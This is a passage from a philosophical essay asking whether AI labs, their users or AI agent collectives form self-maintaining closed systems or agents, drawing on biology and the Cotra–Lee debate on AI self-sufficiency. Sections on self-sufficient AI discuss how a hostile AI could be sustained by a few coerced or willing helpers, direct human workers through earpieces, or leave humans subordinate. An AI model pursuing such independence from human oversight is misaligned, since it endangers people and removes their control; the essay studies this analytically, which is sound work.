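Some writers reject none of the premises outright but disagree about who acts, attributing agency to people rather than to the AI system. Jaeger holds that the agent behind an algorithm is the person who gave it its goals. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, likewise hold that the apparent agency of machines reflects the agency of the people who made them. Farrell and colleagues warn that it is easy to mistake markets and states for agents, and they think people make the same mistake about chatbots.

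The argument as stated cannot rule this out, because closure is at most necessary for agency. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise count a system as autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints, but as an agent only if it also adjusts its dealings with its environment in anticipation of possible futures. A single company plausibly does this, since it has budgets, forecasts and people who decide what to build next. A whole made of several competing labs, their shared suppliers and their investors might be closed without planning in this way.

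### Two difficulties for the defender

One difficulty is that the argument needs dependence on income to be direct, because otherwise the loop doesn't close. Montévil and Mossio kept hunters and cooks separate individuals by calling a similar dependence indirect. If an engineer's dependence on her salary is direct, the rule of maximal closure may make her part of the company rather than a separate individual. If it is indirect, premise 4 is doubtful.

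The best reply is that the loop runs through the engineering organization (its roles, procedures and teams), not through the engineers' bodies. Payroll maintains the organization directly, because without it the roles stay empty, but it maintains an engineer's heart only through a long chain of shopping, cooking and digestion. This reply works if an organization is a constraint in its own right, which critics of the view can dispute.

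The other difficulty is deciding where the whole ends. Butler's scholar thought that people could not live without machines of any kind, and modern societies cannot survive without farms, power grids and hospitals. If these all depend on one another, the largest closed set is something like industrial society, which was closed before anyone built a language model. The argument would then show that AI systems have become a new part of an older system, but it would tell us little about AI companies in particular. Also, an agent needs an environment to act on, and the more the whole includes, the less remains outside it.

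There is some evidence about smaller wholes made of people and code. Gosme (2025), in *Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems*, studied 50 software projects, including Linux and Kubernetes, over 11,042 project-months in total. For each month, Gosme measured how active the developers were and how much of the code they had changed survived afterwards, then used Granger tests to check whether the past of each series helped to predict the other. In young projects, developer activity predicted code survival better than the reverse. The ratio between the two effects was about 0.7, where 1 means they are equal. In mature projects it rose to 0.94.

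We would expect this if developers and code shaped each other. But two things can predict each other without maintaining each other, and Gosme calls the result a necessary sign of closure and does not claim to prove "mechanistic closure". The result also depends on where the line between young and mature is drawn. It holds at 20, 33 and 50 percent, but weakens or reverses at 25 and 40 percent. Gosme also did not measure what supports the developers, such as their salaries, so the study does not test the return path that premise 3 needs.

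### Evolutionary individuals

Evolutionary biologists also have reason to ask whether people and AI could form one individual, because several major transitions in the history of life turned things that once reproduced separately into parts of a larger individual. The complex cell, for example, arose when two microbes merged. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that growing interdependence could lead natural selection to act on humans and AI as a unit. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, in *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), describes a possible division of labor in which humans provide reproduction and energy and AI serves as the informational hub, though it calls the idea speculative.

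The proposal starts from the same growing dependence as premises 2 and 3, but it concerns evolutionary individuality rather than closure. Closure is about how one system keeps itself going, whereas an evolutionary individual belongs to a population whose members vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, so that selection can favor some over others. A mule is closed, but it is sterile and so can't pass on its traits. A chromosome, which Rainey and others count among the products of these transitions, passes from one generation to the next as a unit, but the cell maintains it.

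Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes how a human–AI pair could reproduce. Each child receives an AI device with algorithms copied from its parents' devices, so traits of the partnership pass from one generation to the next. Nobody needs to alter human genes, and the devices don't need to build themselves. But if an outside institution made and repaired all the devices, such pairs could evolve without closure.

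Today's AI systems do not meet the evolutionary standard. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes them as "persistence without descent", because companies retrain and update them and keep the improvements, but no parent produces offspring. Such systems can change the conditions under which people evolve, but the combination of people and AI does not reproduce. Rainey makes a similar point about businesses, which vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. A whole that included the entire AI industry would have no others of its kind to compete with. So the sociotechnical whole could be closed today without being an evolutionary individual.

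Rainey thinks AI could change this for businesses. If a company's routines, knowledge and decision procedures were stored in a portable AI system, someone could copy that system into a new setting, where it would recruit new people and form a company resembling the first. Market competition could then favor the combinations of business and AI that produced the most descendants. He expects such companies would tend to keep the people who complied with the AI's routines. Even then, it would remain an open question whether the combination had a mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, replies to Rainey and Hochberg by asking what else an evolutionary individual would need to be a cognitive one.

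The two approaches also differ on whether the parts can be individuals. In evolutionary theory, individuals can exist inside other individuals, as cells do in an animal, although the inner ones usually lose much of their independence. Under the rule of maximal closure, M and H cannot be individuals inside the company. Neither approach implies that people would control the whole. Rainey points out that one of the two microbes that formed the complex cell gave rise to the nucleus, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. He thinks humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them.

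## The case that the whole is not closed either

The argument for the whole assumes that a lab, its staff and its customers form a closed set. A critic can agree that they need one another but reject that assumption, because mutual need is a weaker relation than closure. Two towns that trade with each other also need each other, for example, but few people would call them one individual.

### What Mossio and Bich rule out

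Mossio and Bich were answering a worry about their own theory when they called closure beyond biology "highly unlikely", a remark that seems to count against companies being closed. They hold that closure gives a system a purpose of its own, which is to go on existing, so if non-living things could be closed, those things would have purposes too. They answer that closure takes great complexity. They think only complex chemical structures could channel matter and energy well enough to keep a whole network of constraints going, and they know of no clear non-biological example outside theoretical and computer models. In their view, a real one would be so complex that it would count as living, or nearly so.

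Mossio and Bich, however, use "non-biological" to mean systems in which no living system serves as a constraint. They don't object in principle to closure in symbioses, ecosystems, or even large climate-regulating systems that include organisms. A lab with its staff and customers also includes organisms, so in this classification it belongs with ecosystems. But somebody would have to demonstrate the mutual upkeep in each case, and Mossio and Bich aren't writing about firms or markets. Still, their remark about unlikelihood counts more directly against the invented company's model and agent software, M and H, which have no living parts.

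Another of Mossio and Bich's arguments is a stronger objection to the claim that the whole is closed. A river alters its own bed, so the water cycle affects the ground that shapes it. They deny that this makes the cycle closed, because the cycle would continue even if rivers did not alter their beds. To be closed, a system has to depend on the effect it has on its own constraints.

Some of the money in the AI industry circulates. A customer pays a lab, the lab pays its engineers and suppliers, and those suppliers spend some of it on the lab's services. Courts, banks and contract law shape this flow. Labs may influence some of these institutions, for instance by lobbying, but the institutions would exist without them. The circulation of money is therefore not evidence of closure. Evidence has to come from things that would run down without the flow, such as the lab's teams and data centers.

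Mossio and Bich also describe a middle case, a candle flame, which melts and vaporizes the wax that feeds it and draws in the oxygen it needs. Specialists disagree about whether such a flame maintains itself. Mossio and Bich think that if it does, it does so through one large-scale pattern, and its parts have no functions. An investment boom, in which rising prices attract the money that raises prices further, might be similar, and could continue for years without being closed.

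Their contrast between organisms and tools raises a further doubt about firms. An organism's goal is its own existence, unlike a knife's. A company's owners may wind it up when that pays better than carrying on, and by their standards the company has then succeeded. A defender can answer that many companies outlast their founders' purposes, and that their managers work hard to keep them alive. But survival is then plausibly the managers' goal rather than the company's.

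### Payment as an indirect link

Montévil and Mossio do not count hunters and cooks as one individual, because the dependence on hunting is indirect. A lab's dependence on customers' payments is also indirect. The money reaches the lab's account, finance staff allocate it, payroll distributes it, and engineers decide whether to stay. Hiring and training come after that. If the thing to be maintained is a working engineering team, customer contracts maintain it only through these steps.

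In the invented company, this removes the direct link from the engineering organization (S) to the customer contracts (U). Every member of a closed set has to depend directly on another member. S no longer depends directly on anything in the list, so it drops out. The data centers (D) depend directly only on S and on the capital markets (K), which were already external, so they drop out too. M and H still depend directly on each other, so they stay.

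Even the contracts may belong to the closed set. They depend directly on M, and the definition lets a member help maintain the others indirectly, as payments do when they support the engineers who train M. On that reading, the closed set consists of a model, its software and the contracts that pay for it, and includes nobody who works at the lab. A critic who wanted to show that nothing larger than an organism is closed would then have excluded the people but still be left with a closed set.

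A more detailed list brings the people back but does not show that the company is a single closed whole. Managers hire and organize engineers, and engineers maintain the systems that managers work with, so the staff may form a closed set by themselves. The company then meets the first two conditions of the definition but divides into two closed sets, with the staff and data centers in one and the model, software and contracts in the other. Montévil and Mossio describe the same pattern for hunters and cooks. The lab's organization and the AI system would then depend on each other, but neither would be part of the other.

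The critic can avoid this result by being equally strict about the link between M and H. If an engineer reviews and installs the code that the model writes, the model maintains the agent software only indirectly. If the software only prepares data and engineers then run the training, the software also maintains the model only indirectly. With both links indirect, nothing in the company is closed except the living people. But as labs let agents install their own changes and run their own training, these links become direct, while payment remains as indirect as before.

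A defender of the view that the whole is closed can reply that customers' payments may maintain the company directly. Direct dependence requires only that one constraint maintain one relevant feature of another without a later step, and a company's solvency may be such a feature. A payment raises the company's balance immediately, and an insolvent company can't go on employing people. This reply works if the constraint being maintained is the legal company that employs the team. If it is the team itself, with its skills and habits of working together, solvency is only a condition for keeping it. The definition doesn't specify which of the two to count as the constraint.

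### Members that a firm does not make

Theorists argued about whether societies and firms could be autopoietic long before anyone asked about AI labs. Whitaker (1995), in the autopoiesis newsletter *The Observer #10*, describes how the two inventors of the term came to disagree on this question.

Varela, the stricter of the two, reserved autopoiesis for closed systems that produce their own components and so form a boundary in space, as a cell does with its membrane. Animal societies have no such boundary, and he thought it "very farfetched" to describe social interactions as the production of components. He objected when other writers applied the idea to human institutions and, later, to families. But he allowed that social systems might be autonomous, meaning that they have organizational closure without producing their components. A chess club whose meetings lead to further meetings might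 qualify, for example.

Closure of constraints falls between Varela's two categories. It requires more than interactions that lead to more interactions, because something has to maintain each constraint, but less than autopoiesis, because the members need not produce all of their own components. Varela's objection to social autopoiesis therefore doesn't settle whether a lab with its users is closed in Montévil and Mossio's sense.

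Maturana was more willing to extend the idea beyond organisms, but he put the individual first and denied that any society exists "beyond the individuals that integrate it". In 1980 he wrote that a worker in a capitalist economy is not a member of the productive society that provides his living and "only works for it". He thought membership required cooperation between equals, and a person who has to accept the terms or go without an income is not cooperating as an equal. By this standard, the badly paid workers who rate model outputs are not members of any whole that includes the lab. Under the closure test, the terms of their work don't matter, only whether the lab and the workers maintain each other.

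In 1987 the two men compromised. They described human societies as similar to organisms, except that an organism leaves its parts very little autonomy, while a human society gives its members as much as possible.

The systems theorist John Mingers objected to social autopoiesis on the grounds that biological processes outside a group, rather than the group itself, produce its members (reported in Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?*, 2024). Members can also leave, and can belong to several groups at once, so it is hard to see how they could mark the group's boundary. According to Whitaker, the German sociologist Peter Hejl likewise denied that social systems maintain themselves, because they don't directly generate their components and the components can withdraw.

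The objection about production is weaker against closure of constraints than against autopoiesis. Montévil and Mossio count replacement as well as repair, and whether something is replaced or repaired depends on the scale. The body repairs a tissue by replacing its cells, and a lab repairs a team by replacing engineers who leave. The parts may also come from outside. The sea slug that Hernández and Vecchi studied takes its chloroplasts from algae and then keeps them working, and a lab does much the same with people whom families and universities have raised and trained.

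The objection about leaving is harder to answer. A lab can replace one engineer, but a whole research team could resign together and join a rival, taking with it the knowledge that the next model depends on. An organ can't decide to move to another animal. Closure strictly allows parts that can leave, and lichens sometimes separate into their partners. But Montévil and Mossio justify direct dependence on the grounds that members of a closed set closely control one another's upkeep, and the freedom to resign limits that control.

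Niklas Luhmann, another German sociologist, avoided both objections by treating communications rather than people as the components of a society. On that view, the whole would include neither the staff nor the machines. Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025) apply his theory to language models in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*. They call data centers and running neural networks allopoietic, meaning that others construct them and they can't reproduce their own parts.

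### Where one lab's whole would end

Mingers's point about multiple membership becomes more serious when there are several labs. Suppose a second company exactly like the invented one competes with it, and both buy chips from the same maker. Assume also that all the links are direct, as the defender of the whole needs them to be. The boundary then depends on whose orders keep the chip maker going:

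- If the chip maker has plenty of other customers and needs neither lab, it is an external constraint, and each lab is a separate closed set of five members.
- If it needs the orders of one lab only, it joins that lab's closed set. The other lab stays separate, although it can't work without the chips.
- If it needs the orders of both, it lies on a loop with each of them. The rule of maximal closure then merges everything into one closed set of eleven, so two companies that are trying to take each other's customers are parts of a single individual.

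In a fourth case, probably closer to how suppliers work, the chip maker needs orders from AI labs but could survive losing any one of them. It then depends on neither lab if we list them separately, but on both if we list "orders from AI labs" as a single item. Kidneys raise a similar problem, since a person can live with one, yet biologists count both as parts of the body. But kidneys don't compete, whereas a lab might do better if its rival disappeared.

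Shared investors raise the same problem as shared suppliers if the investors come to depend on the labs. Shared users and staff are less of a problem. The invented company's list contains contracts, not customers, so a person who subscribes to two chatbots has two contracts, each with one lab. An engineer who moves from one lab to the other leaves one role and takes up another. The reply to Mingers and Hejl is therefore that the parts of the whole are roles and contracts, which belong to one lab even when the people do not. This means that users and engineers, as people, are no longer parts of the whole.

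Montévil and Mossio's tendency to closure, a count of dependencies meant for cases where closed systems merge, gives a faint boundary between the labs in the third case. Starting from the first lab's model, adding the lab's other four members adds eight dependencies. Adding the chip maker adds two more, one in each direction. Adding the second lab's model next adds none, because it has no direct link to anything already counted, and adding the rest of that lab then adds ten. The step that adds none marks a boundary, but it comes after the chip maker, so the chip maker is grouped with whichever lab one counts first. If one counts both labs before the chip maker, it belongs to neither. The boundary therefore depends on the order of counting, which is a problem for anyone who wanted closure to supply a boundary without an observer's choices.

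### Groups that are agents through their members

Tomczyk accepts that observers help draw boundaries but argues that some groups are agents anyway. She applies Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's three conditions to two kinds of system that are not alive as wholes, a person using a device and an organized group. The person and the device count as one system when each continuously affects the other. The group's members set norms by interacting with one another, and those norms then govern what the members do. She borrows an example from the sociologist Dave Elder-Vass, who holds that a queue has the power to make people wait their turn, which none of them has alone.

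On her account, a system of either kind can meet the three conditions because some of its parts are alive. These living members are directly responsible for the system being the source of its actions and having norms. She also reports Fred Cummins's response to the example of the cat that pulls her kitten close for warmth. Cummins points out that if the system is the cat family, the kitten's movement comes from inside it, and he sees no reason to deny that the family is an agent.

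If Tomczyk is right, a lab together with its users could be an agent even if critics are right that it isn't closed in Montévil and Mossio's sense. But her argument applies equally to one user with a chatbot, to the lab without its users, and to the whole industry, so it gives no reason to single out the lab with its users. It also gives the AI system little role, since the people supply the norms and the initiative, as they would with a spreadsheet.

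The defender who compares the model to a heart expects the whole to have something its parts lack, but Tomczyk's wholes get their agency from parts that are already agents. She also grants that pointing to the living members doesn't solve Mingers's problems about production and boundaries, which are the ones that bear on closure. Whether a company can be an agent without closure, through its own decision-making procedures, is a separate question about group agents.

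### Whether the test is too easy to pass

Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, objects that theories of this kind are too liberal. He imagines a gas leak in a laboratory that knocks out any scientist who comes to seal it. The leak contributes to its own persistence, but nobody thinks that persisting is its function. His other example is panic disorder, in which each attack leaves a person more nervous and so makes the next attack more likely, yet the disorder is plainly something going wrong. If closure is this easy to have, showing that a lab and its users are closed would do little to show that they are an individual.

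Defenders of closure can reply that the leak is part of a cycle but not of a closed system, because it stops people from repairing the pipe but doesn't maintain the pipe, the gas supply or the building. They can answer the case of panic attacks with the rule of maximal closure. The processes behind an attack belong to an organism, which is the closed system, and the attacks are a fault by the organism's standard.

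The second answer has a consequence for AI companies. Suppose agents write software so tangled that only agents can maintain it, and the company keeps paying for them although simpler software would serve it better. If the company is the largest closed system, this arrangement is a fault, like a panic disorder, because the standard is the company's survival. If payment is too indirect to close the company, that standard doesn't apply. M and H may then be the largest closed set, and the tangle would be good for them. So a defender of closure who uses the maximal rule to answer Garson can call this arrangement a malfunction only if the whole is closed.

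Another answer to Garson is that closure of constraints is a deliberately general model, and that objecting to it with counterexamples mistakes its purpose. Physicists use the Carnot engine, an idealized heat engine that nobody builds, to understand what limits real ones. Biologists can use closure in a similar way, adding detail for each case. Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto, for example, have used it to study how mammary cells grow in a three-dimensional culture of fibers, where the cells rearrange the fibers and the fibers affect other cells. Montévil and Mossio describe their account as "very general and schematic", which fits this reading.

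On this view, one should judge the theory by whether it leads to good experiments and explanations. An economist could model a lab and its users as a closed system and ask which part would fail first if customers left, or how long the data centers would last without new investment. The model could be useful even if some of its links were indirect, as long as it made them explicit. But a useful model doesn't make the lab and its users an individual, just as the usefulness of the Carnot engine doesn't make a power station frictionless. Someone who defends closure in this way can no longer use it by itself to decide which systems are agents.

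## The case that AI collectives can be closed by themselves

If payments are too indirect to join a lab to its customers, the largest closed set in the invented company may be M and H, the model and its agent software. The pair would soon stop working without the lab's staff and data centers, but this doesn't necessarily rule out closure. Many organisms would also die without help from others, and biologists still count them as organisms.

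### Organisms that need a partner

Hernández and Vecchi doubt that any organism makes every component it needs. Mammals can't synthesize all the amino acids in proteins such as hemoglobin, so they get the missing ones by eating organisms that can. People also depend on other species for several vitamins. Hernández and Vecchi call this outsourcing. Montévil and Mossio distinguish closure from independence, so on their account an animal can be closed even though it needs plants.

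Some species can't even reproduce alone. Aphids, small insects that feed on plant sap, carry *Buchnera* bacteria inside specialized cells. According to *Aphids acquired symbiotic genes via lateral gene transfer*, the partnership is more than 100 million years old, and neither side can now reproduce without the other. The bacteria supply nutrients that are scarce in sap, and aphids without them grow slowly and become sterile. *Buchnera* has only 400 to 600 genes left and lacks some that seem essential for a bacterium.

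Maize can't spread unless people sow it, because its kernels stay tightly on the cob. The kernels of its wild ancestor, a Mexican grass called teosinte, fall off the plant, and animals that eat them carry them elsewhere (Hake and Ross-Ibarra 2015, *The Natural History of Model Organisms*). Farmers began collecting teosinte seeds about nine thousand years ago.

Anyone who calls an aphid or a maize plant an organism can't reject M and H merely because the pair needs people. But maize, like the clover in Butler's novel, needs help only to reproduce, whereas AI systems also need people to keep running.

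A maize plant maintains itself, even though people shaped maize for human purposes. Hake and Ross-Ibarra report that nearly 500 regions of the maize genome show signs of selection during domestication. Being designed by people for human purposes therefore doesn't prevent an AI system from being closed.

*Buchnera* and its host are a closer match for AI systems and labs, since each helps maintain the other. But they are less helpful to the defender of AI collectives because, by the rule of maximal closure, only the pair is closed if the two partners depend on each other directly. The symbiosis argument supports a closed AI collective only if a partner can keep its own closure inside the partnership.

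### Moreno on interdependence

Alvaro Moreno, a philosopher of biology who developed the theory of closure with Mossio, thinks that a system can be closed and still depend on other closed systems. In *¿Qué significa hoy la idea de autonomía para la Biología?* (2017), an essay on how biologists should understand autonomy, he objects that theorists have treated biological autonomy as self-sufficiency. On his account, an autonomous system is closed but precarious, so to survive it has to act on its surroundings, which include other autonomous systems. When two of them happen to help maintain each other, the interaction tends to last, and over time organisms come to depend on one another in many ways. Moreno therefore sees symbiosis as a consequence of autonomy. He calls the closure of the resulting system second-order closure, because its parts are already closed.

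This conflicts with the rule of maximal closure, under which only the whole would count as closed. If Moreno is right, M and H could be closed inside a company that is also closed. But his account starts from parts that are already closed, so it can't show that M and H are.

Moreno also counts a collective as an individual only if its parts are functionally integrated under a regulatory center, which neither a flock of birds nor a colony has. Regulation, in his sense, is a function that adjusts other functions in response to specific conditions, as when one enzyme switches another on or off. It must run on a different time scale from the process it regulates, so a simple feedback loop doesn't qualify.

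Some AI collectives have something like this. An agent that assigns work to other agents, watches the test results and reassigns failed tasks is regulating the project. But in today's labs, people decide when to retrain a model, how much computing power it gets and when to retire it. So it is mostly the staff who regulate M, and by Moreno's criterion the company is a better candidate for an individual than the pair.

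### Whether the engineer is outside or inside

An engineer who repairs the agent software is a constraint, unlike the sunlight that a plant absorbs. She could be an external constraint or a part of the AI system, depending on what the system does for her in return.

If the agents rely on a free code library that a volunteer maintains, and nothing they do keeps her work going, she is an external constraint, like the microbes that protect *Prochlorococcus* in seawater. A salaried engineer who makes the same repairs may be different. Her team is part of the system if it would dissolve without the income the model earns and if that link is direct.

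This answers the simple objection that M and H can't be closed because they need people. The defender still has to show that the two maintain each other, and here they compare less well with organisms. Enzymes and membranes break down quickly, and the cell keeps rebuilding them. Moreno points out that in artificial systems the constraints are very stable and come from outside. Model weights fit that description fairly well. Answering requests doesn't wear them out, and a stored copy can last for years without any help from H. H contributes the next version of the weights. That may be enough, since Montévil and Mossio count replacement as well as repair, but the pair does far less than a cell to maintain itself.

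### Counting dependencies in software

A more modest claim is that an AI collective could be a distinguishable unit within a larger closed system, if its dependencies are dense enough. Montévil and Mossio's "tendency to closure" measures this kind of density by counting the dependencies inside an expanding volume of space.

This procedure doesn't fit software, partly because a model's weights exist in many copies. In addition, one server may handle requests from competing companies, and two agents that repair each other's code may run on different continents. A volume drawn around a data center would contain parts of many collectives, and the count would consist mostly of the upkeep of wiring and cooling.

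An investigator could count dependencies in the network instead of in physical space. She would list every part that can fail and be replaced separately, such as code modules, test suites, stored instructions, models and machines, and divide the staff into teams and procedures by the same rule. For each part, she would record what restored it the last few times it broke and whether a person had to approve the repair. Software projects already log who changed each file, so part of this record exists. She would then compare the number of dependencies inside the proposed collective with the number that cross its boundary.

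The rule for dividing the parts matters a great deal. Of the eight dependencies in the invented company's closed set, two are between M and H, four connect this pair to the rest of the company, and two are among the engineers, contracts and data centers. Suppose H is divided into ten modules, each of which depends on M and on the engineers, as H did, while M depends on each module. There are then 20 dependencies between M and the modules, and 13 connecting M and the modules to the rest of the company. If the agents also take over the upkeep of the modules, so that no module depends on the engineers, the 13 fall to three.

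The AI side now looks dense and well separated. But if we also divide the engineering organization into ten teams, and each relies on two others for training and recruitment, the human side gains 20 links. The fall from 13 to three is better evidence than the rise from two to 20, because it reflects a change in who does the work and not only in how detailed the investigator's list is.

Even a dense AI side would not be closed under the rule of maximal closure. Montévil and Mossio introduced the measure to identify the boundaries of organisms that would each be closed in isolation. M and H meet that condition only if one allows continued outside support from the engineers and data centers.

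Systems may differ in the kind of agency they have as well as the degree. *A Matter of Time* adds two conditions to autonomy and agency, namely goal-directedness (the tendency to maintain what keeps the system viable) and open-endedness (the ability to rebuild the variables and norms that define its own future). López-Díaz and Gershenson treat the four as a partial order, so two systems may each have something the other lacks. A collective of coding agents would be unusual because it plans ahead much better than a bacterium but rebuilds far less of itself. In the paper's account of organisms, agency develops from a system that already maintains itself, whereas the collective would have acquired planning before self-maintenance.

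### Cotra's self-sufficient AI

A defender can concede that AI collectives aren't closed today but argue that their need for people is temporary. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), an essay in Ajeya Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes what the end of that need would look like. Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, wanted a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence, a term that people define in many ways.

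Her milestone is a population of AI systems together with the physical infrastructure that supports it, including chips, the industries that make and power them, and robots to maintain everything. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

To stay switched on, AI collectives would need robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power supply and the buildings. At first they could make more copies of themselves by writing more efficient code or training smaller models to do the same work. Once those gains ran out, they would need more hardware, which means mining high-purity quartz, making silicon wafers, etching chips, and building new data centers and power stations. In the long run they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with their own pollution and prepare for rare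 disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take new science, and that the hardware might eventually be microscopic machines that copy themselves like bacteria.

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI systems clearly lacked the abilities they would need to sustain themselves without people. She thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. If people chose to keep running the power plants and then died, AIs that could have done the job might still be unable to build enough robots in time. Cotra expects deployment to lag ability by a couple of years at most, because AI companies and their suppliers would compete to automate.

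The thought experiment tests closure by removing every human constraint at once. Anything that continues must then be maintained by the AI systems, their machines or nature. Nature doesn't make chips, so if the chips keep being replaced, there must be a loop among the machines. Montévil and Mossio's definition of dependence supports this reading. Under their definition, one constraint depends on another only if it needs features that would not appear without the process the other directs. If robots would take over a repair as soon as the technicians stopped, the machine doesn't depend on the technicians, even while they are still doing the work. Similarly, a farm cat that could live on mice doesn't depend on the food its owner puts out.

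Passing Cotra's test would be good evidence that an AI collective is closed, but a closed collective could still fail it. The test requires growth, which closure does not, and it rules out human helpers, even though a closed system may depend on external constraints. A cow, for example, is closed but would fail an equivalent test in which all the grass died.

The system that would pass is also much larger than an AI collective in the sense used so far. It includes mines, factories and a power grid, while the collective includes only the agents and the software they run in. The argument from the future therefore supports the claim that an entire industry without people could be closed, but it doesn't show whether a team of agents on rented computers is closed.

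### Lee's objections

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree sharply about when AI might become self-sufficient. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

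Lee's doubts come mainly from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose small sidewalk robots delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human support and thin profit margins slowed their spread. He expects that once a humanoid robot is as capable as a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce the hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones that would replace human labor.

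He sees two gaps in the robots themselves. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, which is harder for robots than dancing. And a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repair after a few days. Cotra replies that factories already produce thousands of humanoid robots, and that the bigger obstacle is probably the software that controls them. If so, better AI would make existing robots useful, and their number could grow predictably.

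Lee also raises tacit knowledge, which workers have and manuals leave out. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI systems on these tasks, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by reading, experimenting and learning from mistakes. She also thinks it possible that AI systems far more intelligent than people could do without humanoid robots by designing small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this technology could take decades to develop.

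The interviewer, Clara Collier, asked how anyone could separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy. Chip production depends on thousands of components, and the makers of many of them have less reason to automate. Similarly, Lee argues that if a material comes from one mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do the part of the job that robots can't. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics, which would let AI systems handle many small tasks without a special machine for each.

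Lee predicts that robots will do 95 to 99 percent of a job and a person will do the rest. The system would still fail the strict closure test if even one indispensable repair needed a technician, whatever share of the work the robots did. A graded measure of closure would rise as robots took over more of the work, long before the system passed the strict test.

### Milestones short of self-sufficiency

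Cotra accepts that full self-sufficiency is a late milestone and proposes weaker ones. One is based on the number of people needed to sustain a given population of AIs. She guesses that today's AI population relies on tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map the whole production chain and track this number, because once it falls to thousands, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough to keep a hostile AI system running.

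For another milestone, which concerns skill, Cotra imagines a thousand unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces, with an AI system telling them what to do. Lee agrees that something like this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, although he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers and hopes they would refuse.

In the earpiece case, the AI system depends on the workers' manual labor. If it also runs the farms and payrolls that keep the workforce together, the workforce depends on it too. The closed set would then include people, as it would in a lab today, but the AI would do the regulating. By Moreno's criterion, this would be a more integrated individual than a lab and its customers, and people would have a role in it like that of tissue in an organism.

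In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds by what happens when one removes people or machines from a sector of the economy. In farming, for example, removing people would always have cut output to zero, because tractors don't harvest by themselves.

| Threshold | Definition |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Removing all the people cuts output by less than 100 percent |
| Parity | Removing the AIs slows progress more than removing the people |
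| Supremacy | Removing the people increases output |

She applies adequacy, parity and supremacy both to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything from chip factories to power plants. She judged that research was close to adequacy but probably not there yet, and expected production to follow. Parity and supremacy compare the value of people with the value of machines, which is irrelevant to closure. Adequacy in production comes closest to the closure test, because it is the point at which removing people would no longer stop upkeep completely.

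But adequacy isn't enough, because production also has to keep pace with wear. Suppose that AIs running on a million chips could make 50,000 new chips a year without human help, while 200,000 wore out. Production would be adequate by Cotra's definition, yet the number of chips would fall by 150,000 in the first year. Fewer AIs could then run the factories, so production would probably fall too. The system would persist only if the AIs running on each chip made, on average, at least one replacement before it failed.

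Both forecasters would watch the number, cost, reliability and dexterity of humanoid robots for reasons to change their minds. Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. She would also look for robots of any kind taking over more of the work in chip factories and power plants. Specialized robots would not persuade Lee, since he expects them to leave a small but essential role for people. If companies started to produce humanoid robots in rapidly growing numbers, even with poor hands, he would take it as a sign that he was wrong.

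### Whether the obstacle is permanent

Rubin and colleagues object to describing AI agents as closed. They grant that recent models can adapt within a conversation, act through tools and respond to the results, and store memories that affect later behavior, all of which creates a kind of circularity. But they write that the agents' feedback loops "do not regenerate the constraints that make those loops possible". Information circulates, while the objectives, training procedures, computers and energy still come from outside. They regard AI agents as engineered approximations of closure.

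The objection is plainly right about hardware, since no team of software agents makes its own chips. But it is too strong for software, because Lopopolo's agents wrote and repaired the tests and tools that shaped their later work, and those tests and tools are constraints. Rubin and colleagues don't say how many constraints a closed system has to regenerate. If it has to regenerate all the constraints that make its activity possible, the objection can still succeed, but then *Prochlorococcus* isn't closed either. If regenerating some of them is enough, M and H may be closed.

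They also claim that, in principle, no algorithm can fully capture closure. They don't deny that a computer can simulate parts of an organism, but they argue that following rules from one state to the next can't fully describe how a system produces the conditions of its own existence. One of their arguments uses the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can do this for every program. They argue that establishing closure would require verifying that every loop of dependencies completes in finite time, and that no general method can do this either. They conclude that living systems are processes that never halt, and that computer simulations of them are frozen approximations.

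This doesn't settle the case of AI systems. Operating systems and web servers also run without a built-in end, so not halting doesn't set organisms apart from software. The halting problem rules out a method that works for every possible system, but a person can still check a particular list of dependencies by hand, such as the invented company's. Rubin and colleagues would reply that such a list isn't what Rosen meant by closure, and they acknowledge that his claims about computability remain in dispute. Even if they are right about algorithms, Cotra's self-sufficient population would be a physical system of robots, factories and power plants. If it were closed, the loop would run through these machines as well as code.

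Jaeger raises a related difficulty. Computers separate software from hardware so that the same machine can run any program, but in a cell the two are inseparable, because the genome specifies the enzymes that read it. Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate closure, citing cellular automata and programs that rewrite their own rules. But he points out that nobody builds current AI on those principles, and he denies that putting an algorithm into a robot would be enough. He considers true agency "extremely unlikely" within the current framework and thinks it would take new materials and new kinds of computer. If anyone does create artificial general intelligence, he expects it to come from a biology laboratory.

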